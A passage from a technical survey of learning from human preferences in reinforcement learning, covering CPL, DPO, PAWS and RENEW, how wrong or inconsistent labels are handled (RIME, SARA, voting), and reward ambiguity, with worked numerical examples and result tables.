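Suppose a task lasts one step and offers two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the best policy picks the first action 73% of the time and the second 27%. $V^*$ is 1.31, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, which are the logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27.

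CPL replaces the unknown advantages with the log-probabilities of the policy being trained:

$$d = \alpha\Big[\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The loss on a pair is still $\log(1+e^{-d})$. Because a policy's probabilities add up to 1 in every state, its log-probabilities are always the advantages for some reward function. Training becomes a single stage of supervised learning.

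In the corridor example, the agent takes two steps towards the goal in clip A and two steps away from it in clip B. If the policy steps towards the goal with probability $p$ everywhere, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$.

| Policy's probability of stepping towards the goal | A's summed log-probability | B's summed log-probability | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the person picks A |
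|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.39 | −1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 60% | −1.02 | −1.83 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 88% | −0.26 | −4.24 | 98% | 0.02 |

If 98% of people choose A, as the regret model predicted, the average loss is lowest when the policy steps towards the goal about 88% of the time. If everyone chooses A, the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 100%.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy given unlimited human answers that follow the regret model. With a limited number, very different policies can fit the answers equally well. In their example, a state has three actions, and people have compared only the first two and preferred each half the time. A policy that splits its choices evenly between those two has the same loss as one that takes the third action 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The second policy is riskier because it mostly takes an action nobody has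 judged.

To fix this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which breaks ties in favour of actions that appear in the data. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that sticks to the two known actions and 1.43 for the one that favours the third. They usually trained the policy to imitate all the segments before using any comparisons, although this step hurt performance on some tasks.

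### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, has almost the same loss. The prompt $x$ is the state and the whole response $y$ is the action. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as a reference, and the lead of the chosen response $y^+$ over the rejected one $y^-$ is

$$d = \alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

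Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, while the new model gives them −39 and −41. The chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's has risen by 4, from −2 to 2. Multiplying this increase by $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a lead of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51, down from 0.69 before training.

Hejna and colleagues derive DPO from the regret model by assuming that the task ends after one action. The advantage of a response is then its reward minus $V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. To include DPO's reference model, the derivation replaces the bonus for varied actions with a penalty for departing from that model. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO, like CPL, compares sums along two sequences.

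| | CPL | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Segments, which may start in different states | Responses to the same prompt |
| What people are assumed to judge by | Regret | Reward |
| When the task ends | After any number of steps | After one action |
| Reference model | Optional | Required |

Both methods assume that the logistic curve describes how often people choose the worse item. CPL also requires a value for how much people discount later steps, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard to find in practice.

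Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the existing theory for DPO covers only one-step tasks and environments without randomness. They also cite findings that DPO tends to make a model nearly deterministic. This can happen in the corridor, where unanimous answers keep pushing the policy towards a single action.

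### CPL against two-stage methods

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The segments were 64 steps long and came from recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time on most tasks. They mainly compared CPL with P-IQL, which learns a reward model from the comparisons and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm. A simpler baseline trained a policy to imitate all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks.

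| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 segments, all pairs compared, robot's state | 51% | 56% | 67% |
| 2,500 segments, all pairs compared, camera images | 53% | 61% | 65% |
| 20,000 segments, each compared once, robot's state | 51% | 63% | 68% |
| 20,000 segments, each compared once, camera images | 54% | 65% | 65% |

CPL's largest gain came from the dataset that would be hardest to collect from people. Comparing all pairs of 2,500 segments gives about 3.1 million labels. A person would have to make about 25,000 comparisons to produce them, even if the answers never contradicted each other and an efficient sorting algorithm chose the pairs. With one comparison per segment and camera images, the two methods performed about equally well, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter of the parameters.

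A program labeled the pairs by estimating each segment's regret, so the labels were designed to fit CPL's assumptions. But the estimates were rough. Hejna and colleagues calculated regret in four ways that should be equivalent in theory, and any two of them agreed on only 44% to 74% of the pairs.

Hejna and colleagues also used the human labels collected for Preference Transformer on Hopper and a two-legged walker. CPL averaged 85 on four datasets, compared with 88 for Preference Transformer and 80 for P-IQL. On one Hopper dataset, CPL scored 109 and Preference Transformer 87, but on one walker dataset, CPL scored 48 and Preference Transformer 77. They suspect that the person who labelled the walker data followed a fixed set of rules rather than judging by regret.

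With only 100 or 500 human labels per dataset, CPL also needed extra labels. The researchers first trained a network to predict people's choices from whole segments, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. They stress that this network is not a reward model, because it doesn't score single steps. But it is still a learned substitute for human judgment, and CPL inherits its mistakes.

### Comparisons made from rewards

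Khorasani and colleagues use a similar loss when a numerical reward is available. Their method, Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), compares two actions in the same state, with

$$d = \alpha\big[\log\pi(a^+\mid s) - \log\pi(a^-\mid s)\big].$$

The comparisons can come from people, or a program can make them from rewards. For a state in the agent's stored experience, the program compares the action the agent chose there with the action it chose in the most similar other state, and labels the action with the higher estimated return as preferred. The policy then learns from this label.

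Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this leads to the same policy as soft actor-critic (SAC), the maximum-entropy algorithm used in PEBBLE. Suppose the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and the lead of action $a$ over action $b$ is $\beta[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)]$. The loss is lowest when the policy's lead matches this for every pair, which requires

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

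This is SAC's best policy when the bonus for varied actions has a weight of $\alpha/\beta$.

In the reported experiment, DFA matched or beat SAC on six simulated control tasks and trained more smoothly. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance, because the program based its comparisons on returns that the agent estimated from those rewards.

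In a second experiment, the agent learned only from comparisons of whole trajectories. On a grid where 40% of the agent's moves went in the opposite direction, DFA learned faster than a reward model followed by PPO. In the main test, each label was the majority vote of 500 simulated annotators. Even if each annotator picked the better trajectory only 55% of the time, the majority would be right about 99% of the time, so these labels were far more accurate than one person's answers. Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern with smaller panels.

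Sparse rewards, which may indicate only whether a run succeeded, can also supply the comparisons. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a policy by contrasting successful runs with failures. Qiu and colleagues also generate artificial behaviour unlike anything in the recordings and include it in the contrast, which addresses the unjudged third action more directly than CPL's $\lambda$ does. They report large improvements over earlier offline methods. The method doesn't require anyone to compare clips, although a person or an automatic check must still identify which runs succeeded.

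### Weighting whole segments

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, go back to learning advantages with a separate network. PAWS stands for "Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments". The network learns from the cross-entropy loss on summed advantages, and the method never tries to turn it into a valid advantage function. The policy imitates the recorded segments, giving more weight to those with a higher total:

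$$\text{weight of } \sigma = e^{A(\sigma)/\eta}, \qquad A(\sigma) = \sum_t A(s_t,a_t).$$

In PAWS, Taranovic and colleagues give every action in a segment the same weight because the labels constrain only the segment's total advantage. Suppose the correct advantages of two steps are 1 and 1, but the network has learned 3 and −1. The total is 2 in both cases, so no comparison of the whole segment reveals the mistake. With $\eta = 1$, weighting each step separately would give the first action about 55 times as much influence as the second.

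The temperature $\eta$ determines how selective the policy is. Taranovic and colleagues choose it through the effective number of segments,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of segment $i$. If three segments have totals of 2, 0 and −2, the effective number is 1.3 with $\eta = 1$ and 2.6 with $\eta = 4$. On the robot arm tasks, they set $\eta$ so that the effective number was 10% of the segments.

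They compared the methods on ten Meta-World tasks. The recordings came from four policies that ranged from poor to good, and the labels came from the action probabilities of the best policy, which reflect its advantages. The table shows average success rates. The PAWS results are for its simpler network.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without preferences | 46% | 57% |
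| CPL | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| Weighting each step separately | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS | 51% | 78% |

PAWS had a clear lead with 500 comparisons, but with 50 it was barely ahead of Preference Transformer and did worse than plain imitation on several tasks. Cutting the segments into shorter pieces for the policy update also lowered success, from 78% with 64 steps to 64% with 8 steps. This fits the explanation that the totals are more reliable than the individual advantages.

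Ten people who had not written the paper each labelled 50 pairs for two of the tasks. PAWS succeeded 86% of the time at opening a door, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer, 74% for imitation and 56% for CPL. PAWS succeeded 56% of the time at pressing a button, and Preference Transformer 55%.

The recordings suited PAWS because a segment from a good policy consists mostly of good actions. If a clip shows a high flip and then a stumble, PAWS imitates both with the same weight. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting single steps would probably work better if action quality varied a lot within each segment. Random noise in the recorded actions made such variation more likely in the original CPL experiments.

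### The case for keeping a reward model

The labels probably don't explain CPL's poor results with 50 comparisons, because they reflected advantages, as CPL assumes. Taranovic and colleagues argue that methods without a reward model struggle when labels are scarce. Their results support this, since P-IQL and Preference Transformer did better than CPL with both 50 and 500 comparisons. The policies in this test learned only from the segments in the compared pairs. The test therefore left out one of the main benefits of a reward model, which can normally score thousands of other recordings as well.

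A policy trained with CPL can score new behaviour by summing its log-probabilities, but it can't improve by training on those scores. Hejna and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\log\pi$ is the reward, the best maximum-entropy policy is $\pi$ itself. A reward model doesn't have this limit. An agent can try unrecorded behaviour, and the model may correctly rate it above everything in the dataset.

A separate reward is also easier to inspect and reuse. A designer can check whether it rewards a high flip more than a clean landing, which is especially easy if the reward is a small decision tree like those of Bewley and colleagues. A policy mixes what people want with how the training environment works, so it can fail when the environment changes, as in the corridor with the moved goal. A reward for reaching the goal could even train a robot with a different body.

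These benefits depend on the reward model being accurate for the new behaviour. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* keeps the two stages but attributes reward hacking and the difficulty of the second stage to states and actions that the dataset doesn't support. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, take an intermediate approach by fitting a value function to the comparisons. They report that this works much better than training the value function with the standard loss.

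*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents Sim-OPRL, a method that uses a reward model when an agent can't practise. Sim-OPRL first trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state, on recordings. It then generates new trajectories in the world model and collects preferences between them. These preferences train the reward model but not the world model.

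### Repairing a world model

Asking people to compare imagined trajectories is risky if the world model is wrong. Suppose the model lets a robot pass through walls in a maze. One imagined trajectory reaches the goal in three steps by going through a wall, and another takes seven steps around it. A person who is asked which trajectory does the task better may choose the shorter one, and the agent will learn to plan routes through walls.

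Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, ask which trajectory is more realistic, and use the answer to correct the world model itself. They replace the partial return with the log-likelihood of the transitions,

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\hat T$ is the probability that the world model gives to the next state. The lead is $d = \ell(\sigma^+) - \ell(\sigma^-)$, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. CPL makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely, while this loss makes their consequences more likely.

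Suppose a robot tries to walk into a wall, and the world model gives a 50% probability that the robot stays put and a 40% probability that it passes through. If a person judges staying put more realistic, the predicted probability of that answer is 0.5/(0.5+0.4), or 56%, and the loss is 0.59. Once training changes the probabilities to 90% and 5%, the loss falls to 0.05.

Most randomly chosen transitions would be ones that the model already predicts well. RENEW therefore concentrates on those where it is uncertain:

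1. Train three copies of the world model and measure where their predictions disagree.
2. Pick starting states, favouring those with more disagreement, and choose actions at random.
3. Sample several possible next states from the model for each starting state and action.
4. Ask which next state is most plausible, and pair it with each of the others.
5. Train the model on these pairs, measure the disagreement again and repeat.

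The method doesn't train on the original recordings during the repair, which helps if they are private or too large to share. In the experiments, each comparison covered a single transition, because errors accumulate over longer imagined trajectories.

A program that knew the true next state supplied all the labels, always choosing the prediction closer to it. The first experiment trained world models from scratch on four small puzzles, without RENEW's selection rule. With a million labels, the models were at least as accurate as models trained directly on 1,000 real transitions. The two methods were nearly even on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes, but on a sliding-tile puzzle the error was 0.01 with comparisons and 0.66 with real transitions. At four seconds each, a million labels would take a person over 1,100 hours. A real transition is much more informative than a comparison because it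 shows exactly what happens next, while a comparison shows only which of two predictions is closer, and both may be wrong.

Repairing an existing model took far fewer labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models of mazes on 500 transitions per network, then corrected them with 1,600 labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before repair | Random starting states | RENEW |
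|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The advantage over random starting states is clearest in the smallest maze, and the confidence intervals overlap in the two largest ones. On Sokoban, after 100,000 labels, random selection had raised the pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW had lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random selection overwrites correct predictions, which RENEW mostly leaves unchanged.

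The experiments measured prediction errors and disagreement between the networks, but not whether an agent that plans in the repaired model does better in the real maze. A model that is right 97% of the time may still wrongly predict that the agent can pass through one of the walls, and a planner that searches for shortcuts is likely to find that error.

RENEW did less well when states were continuous. On two classic control problems, a car that has to get up a hill and a two-link pendulum, it had larger errors than random selection when each query offered two candidates. With eight candidates per query, which meant fewer training updates for the same number of labels, it did better on the pendulum. When a query offers two candidates, both come from the same predicted bell curve and usually lie close to its centre, so they are nearly tied. The program could still measure which was closer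 to the truth, but a person might see no difference.

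## What happens when the labels are wrong or contradict each other?

A person who sees no difference between two clips may still pick one, and the loss treats that pick like any other label. Wrong and contradictory labels have at least four causes, and collecting more labels helps with only some of them.

| Cause | Example with Hopper | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The viewer presses the wrong key | Correct answers outnumber the slips |
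| Clips too alike | Two falls look almost the same | The answers approach an even split, which is correct |
| A changed mind | The viewer praises any jump at first, and later only a full rotation | Old and new answers keep contradicting each other |
| Different wishes | One viewer wants height, another a clean landing | The larger group outvotes the smaller one |

A separate latent for each user, as in VPL, deals only with different wishes.

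### Three trajectories in a circle

Suppose someone prefers trajectory A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the model gives them scores $a$, $b$ and $c$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = \log(1+e^{-(a-b)}) + \log(1+e^{-(b-c)}) + \log(1+e^{-(c-a)}).$$

The three leads always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Because $\log(1+e^{-d})$ is convex in the lead $d$, its average over the three pairs is at least its value at the average lead of zero, which is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The loss reaches this minimum only when the three scores are equal, so that the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would put two of the three pairs in the person's order, but the average loss would rise to 0.92 because the third pair, which the model gets confidently wrong, has a loss of 2.13.

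On the same cycle, by contrast, Soft-TAC with $\alpha = 1$ has an average loss of 1 for equal scores and 0.81 for scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen. The model therefore ends up with one of the three orderings that get two pairs right, depending on where training started.

Minimizing cross-entropy can also produce an ordering that agrees with fewer of the person's answers than another ordering would. Suppose the person repeats only the first answer, so that A beats B twice, B beats C once and C beats A once. The loss is lowest when A leads C by 0.42 and C leads B by 0.42. The resulting ordering, A, C, B, agrees with two of the four answers, while A, B, C would agree with three. This happens because cross-entropy ranks the trajectories here by their share of wins, and C won one of its two comparisons while B won one of three.

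Researchers disagree about how often people really produce cycles. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites psychological research against the assumption that preferences are transitive. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which violations mostly involve options of nearly equal value, and gross violations are rare after allowing for random error. If this second body of work is right, it is reasonable to give the options in most cycles equal scores.

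### How consistent are people?

Rajaram and colleagues cite studies in which labellers disagreed about 25% of the time. Two labellers would disagree about that often if each mislabelled 15% of pairs by accident, or if both were careful but had different preferences on a quarter of the pairs.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of Hopper, telling them only that it should learn backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a hand-written backflip reward. Cheng and colleagues call this an error rate, but the reward formula may be wrong instead. In the drone study by Merk and colleagues, the annotator had written the reward formula and still disagreed with it on 39% of pairs.

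People's standards also appear to change while they watch an agent learn. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed feedback from 50 people who continuously scored agents from −1 to 1 as the agents learned to bowl, find treasure or play hide-and-seek. The same person often gave very different scores at different times to clips that looked nearly identical. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. They support this with plots and example clips, but don't report how often scores were inconsistent. Each clip contained only three images, so people may also have been reacting to what had happened just before it.

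The evidence is firmer for ratings of text. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or similar text more than once. They found 683 such pairs of ratings in PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI responses, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of them. The typical annotator's scores differed that much in 56% of their pairs, so a few consistent people with many repeated ratings must have lowered the overall figure.

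In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, the rate was 36%. That figure overstates inconsistency, because in more than half of the pairs, one prompt really was more harmful than the other. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. However, these ratings are scores, and people seem to be more consistent when they compare items than when they score them.

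### Language models as judges

Some systems replace the person with a language model, so the model's consistency matters too. Ford and colleagues gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked about flights, flats and hotel rooms. They asked for the most this person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If a model's answers to the first question are \$400 for one flight and \$340 for another, and both have the same listed price, its answer to the second should be \$60.

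The researchers asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. In 2% to 13%, they clearly favoured opposite offers. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant differences, but it also had the largest errors on hotels, so its answers probably varied too much for the test to detect a contradiction.

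A system that collects only comparisons never mixes these two kinds of question, so a test like the cycle above is more relevant to it. That test checks whether the direct difference between two offers equals the sum of the differences along a path through a third. Between 6% and 69% of these checks failed, but at most 4% showed a clear reversal. The reversals matter more than the failures because a preference label records only the choice. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their audit can't show whether models are less consistent than the people they replace.

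### Simulated careless teachers

Testing every method with real people would be slow, and nobody knows their true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore wrote programs that know the true reward $r$ but judge imperfectly. The programs choose the first clip with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta D}}, \qquad D = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\big(r^1_t - r^2_t\big),$$

where $H$ is the length of the clips. A larger $\beta$ makes the choices less random, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps before the end counts for about 35% of its value.

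| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | Picks at random with the probabilities above, with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer, but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are low |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Compares totals with $\gamma = 0.9$ |

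PEBBLE and Preference PPO did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip worked better than the Oracle's perfect labels. This makes sense if the clips are too alike, because the Oracle's label pushes the model to separate two clips just as strongly when the true difference between them is tiny.

The Mistake teacher gets 10% of its labels wrong, twice the 5% that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. How much harm this does depends on the task. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE scored 877 on a walking task with perfect labels, 749 with 10% of labels reversed and 431 with 30% reversed. Its success rate at pressing a button fell from 100% to 93% and then to 22%. The runs with 30% errors had twice as many labels as those with 10%, but the extra labels did not make up for the extra errors.

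### Filtering and flipping suspect labels

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the reward model to find labels that are probably wrong. A network tends to learn general patterns before it memorises exceptions, so a label with an unusually high loss is suspect. Suppose the loss on correct labels is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so if the label is wrong, its loss must be at least

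$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, this threshold is 1.71, which corresponds to a probability of 18%. RIME estimates $\rho$ from the labels it accepted as correct in the previous update. It also adds a tolerance to the threshold, which shrinks during training, because a correct label may have a high loss if the behaviour is new. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold, ignores those between the threshold and 6.9, and reverses those above 6.9 before training on them. A loss above 6.9 means that the model gives the label a probability of less than one in a thousand.

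An inaccurate reward model may discard correct labels and become less accurate. RIME therefore warm-starts the reward model by training it to predict PEBBLE's exploration bonus before any labels are collected.

The table compares PEBBLE with several modified versions when 30% of the labels are wrong. It gives returns for the walking tasks and success rates for the robot arm tasks.

| Method | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Button | Hammer |
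|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping the labels with the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). This does little to limit the effect of a wrong label, because a label that strongly contradicts the model still produces a gradient of about 0.95, instead of 1, on the difference in predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the predicted probability instead, which does reduce the gradient from such a label.

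The mean absolute error is the same as Soft-TAC with $\alpha = ½$, up to a constant factor. This table is therefore an independent test of that kind of loss, which helped a lot on the button task and hardly at all on the walker task.

RIME clearly outperforms dropping the worst labels on the walker, but its lead on the four-legged robot is negligible. It also needed many labels, from 1,000 for the walker to 80,000 for the hammer task. With 500 labels on the walker, its score fell from 909 to 493 when the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 30%.

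In the test with the five students, RIME learned repeated backflips from 100 labels and did much better than PEBBLE. RIME struggled with 30% random errors in simulation, so its success with the students' labels is another reason to doubt that 40% of their answers were mistakes.

Randomly reversing labels imitates slips but not the other causes of wrong labels. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) object that most earlier work used errors unrelated to what the clips show. They propose errors that depend on the trajectories' features, on how similar the two trajectories are, or on the margin between them, as well as errors made by a language model. Errors tied to a feature could get past a filter like RIME's. If a camera angle makes bad landings look good, for example, the model can learn that pattern and then treat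 the correct labels as suspect.

### Rewards from similarity

Rajaram and colleagues point out that under cross-entropy, once a model scores the better clip well above the other, a wrong label produces a much larger gradient than a correct one. When the scores differ by 3, the gradient is 20 times as large.

Their method, SARA, avoids this by breaking up the pairs. It puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, with tied clips in both. During training, an encoder turns random subsets of each set into vectors. A contrastive loss pulls vectors from the same set together and pushes the two sets apart. The finished encoder then summarises the whole preferred set as one vector $z^*$, and the reward at time $t$ is

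$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*),$$

where $z_t$ encodes the trajectory up to that point. A few mislabelled clips have little effect because they don't resemble the rest of their set.

Rajaram and colleagues took datasets of 100 to 500 labelled pairs for Hopper, for a two-legged walker and for a robot in a kitchen, and reversed some of the labels. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, a version of Preference Transformer that drops the labels with the largest losses, and DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model. The table gives the average score over six datasets.

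| Method | No reversals | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| Preference Transformer, dropping labels | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |
| DPPO | 70 | 68 | 55 | 52 |
| SARA | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |

SARA outperforms Preference Transformer only at error rates of 20% and above. The difference is significant across all tasks and error rates (p < 0.01), although the test counts results from four error rates on the same dataset as separate evidence.

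An agent can also score well when the learned reward is poor. On one walker dataset with 40% reversals, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.14 with the true rewards, yet the agent still scored 94. The offline algorithm evidently learned to walk from the recordings despite the reward. SARA's rewards correlated better with the true ones in every test, which is more direct evidence for the method than a good score.

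Breaking up the pairs loses information, however. If Hopper stumbles in one clip and falls flat in another, the clip with the stumble joins the preferred set, even if it would lose to almost any other clip. Rajaram and colleagues recommend SARA for unreliable labels and don't claim that it should replace Bradley-Terry models when labels are good.

### Pooling labels from many people

Crowdsourced labels contain differences between annotators as well as each person's own mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) keeps a single reward model but limits how finely it can distinguish one step from another. An encoder turns each state and action into a bell curve over a latent variable, and a decoder turns a sample from that curve into a reward. As in VPL, a Kullback-Leibler penalty pulls the curves towards the standard bell curve, but here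 the latent variable describes a step instead of a person. Storing details about a particular step raises the penalty, so the model is less able to memorise one odd label.

The penalty needs to be strong. On a running task, raising its weight from 1 to 10 to 100 raised the agent's score from about 200 to 400 to nearly 600. The method also trains several reward models and gives more weight to those whose curves are furthest from the standard one, on the assumption that they are the most informative about the step. However, a model that has memorised a wrong label could also have a curve far from the standard one, and so appear confident.

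Xue and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable labels with 100 simulated annotators. Each had an error rate between 0% and 20%, and some were also random or short-sighted. PEBBLE's score on the walker fell to about half its score with perfect labels, and the new method recovered almost all of the loss. Both methods did worse with one careless annotator than with perfect labels, and the new method's advantage over PEBBLE grew as the number of annotators rose to 10 and then 100. All 100 annotators judged by the same true reward, so the experiment covers different kinds of carelessness but doesn't test what happens when people want different things.

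Ji and Chen use voting, which they tested on feedback from real people without adding artificial errors. Because a person's standards can change over time, they compare only clips that the person scored within the same five seconds. Ten scored clips in such a window give 45 pairs, and scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. They use these comparisons to train a reward model for each of the 50 people. All 50 models then vote on each pair, and the averaged votes become a label for training a final model, so a divided vote gives a label close to a tie.

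The individual models beat an earlier method that predicts scores directly when the feedback came from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, the individual models fell slightly behind the earlier method on the treasure task, but voting stayed ahead of it on every task. Voting also beat a reward designed by experts on the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks.

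Part of this gain comes from using 50 people's feedback instead of one person's. A fairer baseline is a single model trained on everyone's comparisons. Voting outperformed that model on two of the three tasks but did worse on bowling.

Voting reduces the effect of mistakes if people make them independently. But when people want different things, voting can create contradictions that no individual expressed. Suppose three viewers rank three trajectories as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each viewer is consistent, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form the cycle from the start of this section, and cross-entropy is again lowest when all three scores are equal, which matches no viewer's ranking.

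### Labels with no preference behind them

All these remedies assume that the annotator has a preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have none, drawing on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. No loss can recover a preference from such answers. Soft-TAC's noise theorem, for example, doesn't apply because it requires the right answer to be the more likely one, and there is no right answer when the annotator has no preference.

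Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and recommend different treatment for each:

- If the person has no real preference, leave the label out or reduce its weight.
- If the person makes up a preference on the spot, depending on what stands out, improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
- If the answer results from a misunderstanding or careless reading, fix the task or screen the annotators.
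- If the preference is genuine, train on it, and keep real differences between people.

Of 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical text, 57% were judged to reflect no real preference and 32% a preference made up on the spot. These percentages cover only answers already found to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common such labels are overall.

To find these labels, they propose four checks, which would be easy to adapt to trajectories:

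| Check | Possible version for clips |
|---|---|
| Consistency over time | Show the same pair again on another day |
| Consistency across wordings | Ask the same question in different words |
| Consistency across orders | Swap the left and right clips |
| Consistency across items | See whether someone who favours clean landings in one pair does so in others |

None of these checks would detect two people who consistently understand "better" in different ways. That requires interviews or a statistical comparison of groups.

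Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' errors are not symmetric, in reply to the objection that a richer noise model could handle them, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain some of this, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter may therefore favour people who use only the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces better reward models.

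Their argument applies most strongly to questions about values, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. A clean backflip is clearly better than a fall, but people may not have a stable preference between two styles of driving.

A researcher could check how consistent a person's answers are by repeating some comparisons. Repeating 50 of Hopper's 900 would take about three minutes. Suppose the person gives the same answer on 82% of the repeats. They might be making slips on 10% of all answers, since both answers would then be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. Random guesses on 36% of the pairs and perfect answers on the rest would produce the same figure. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the changed answers are concentrated in pairs that look alike.

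## Does agreement with the comparisons guarantee good behaviour?

Even if a person compares trajectories consistently and without mistakes, their answers don't fully determine the reward, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same answers. When data is limited, a reward model can also order nearly every test pair correctly and still train an agent that behaves badly.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

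Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1 point for finishing its task, which ends the run. It can finish in 3 steps or stall for 10. The table shows how the totals change if every step earns an extra 0.5 points.

| | Finish in 3 steps | Stall for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 added to every step | 2.2 | 4.0 |
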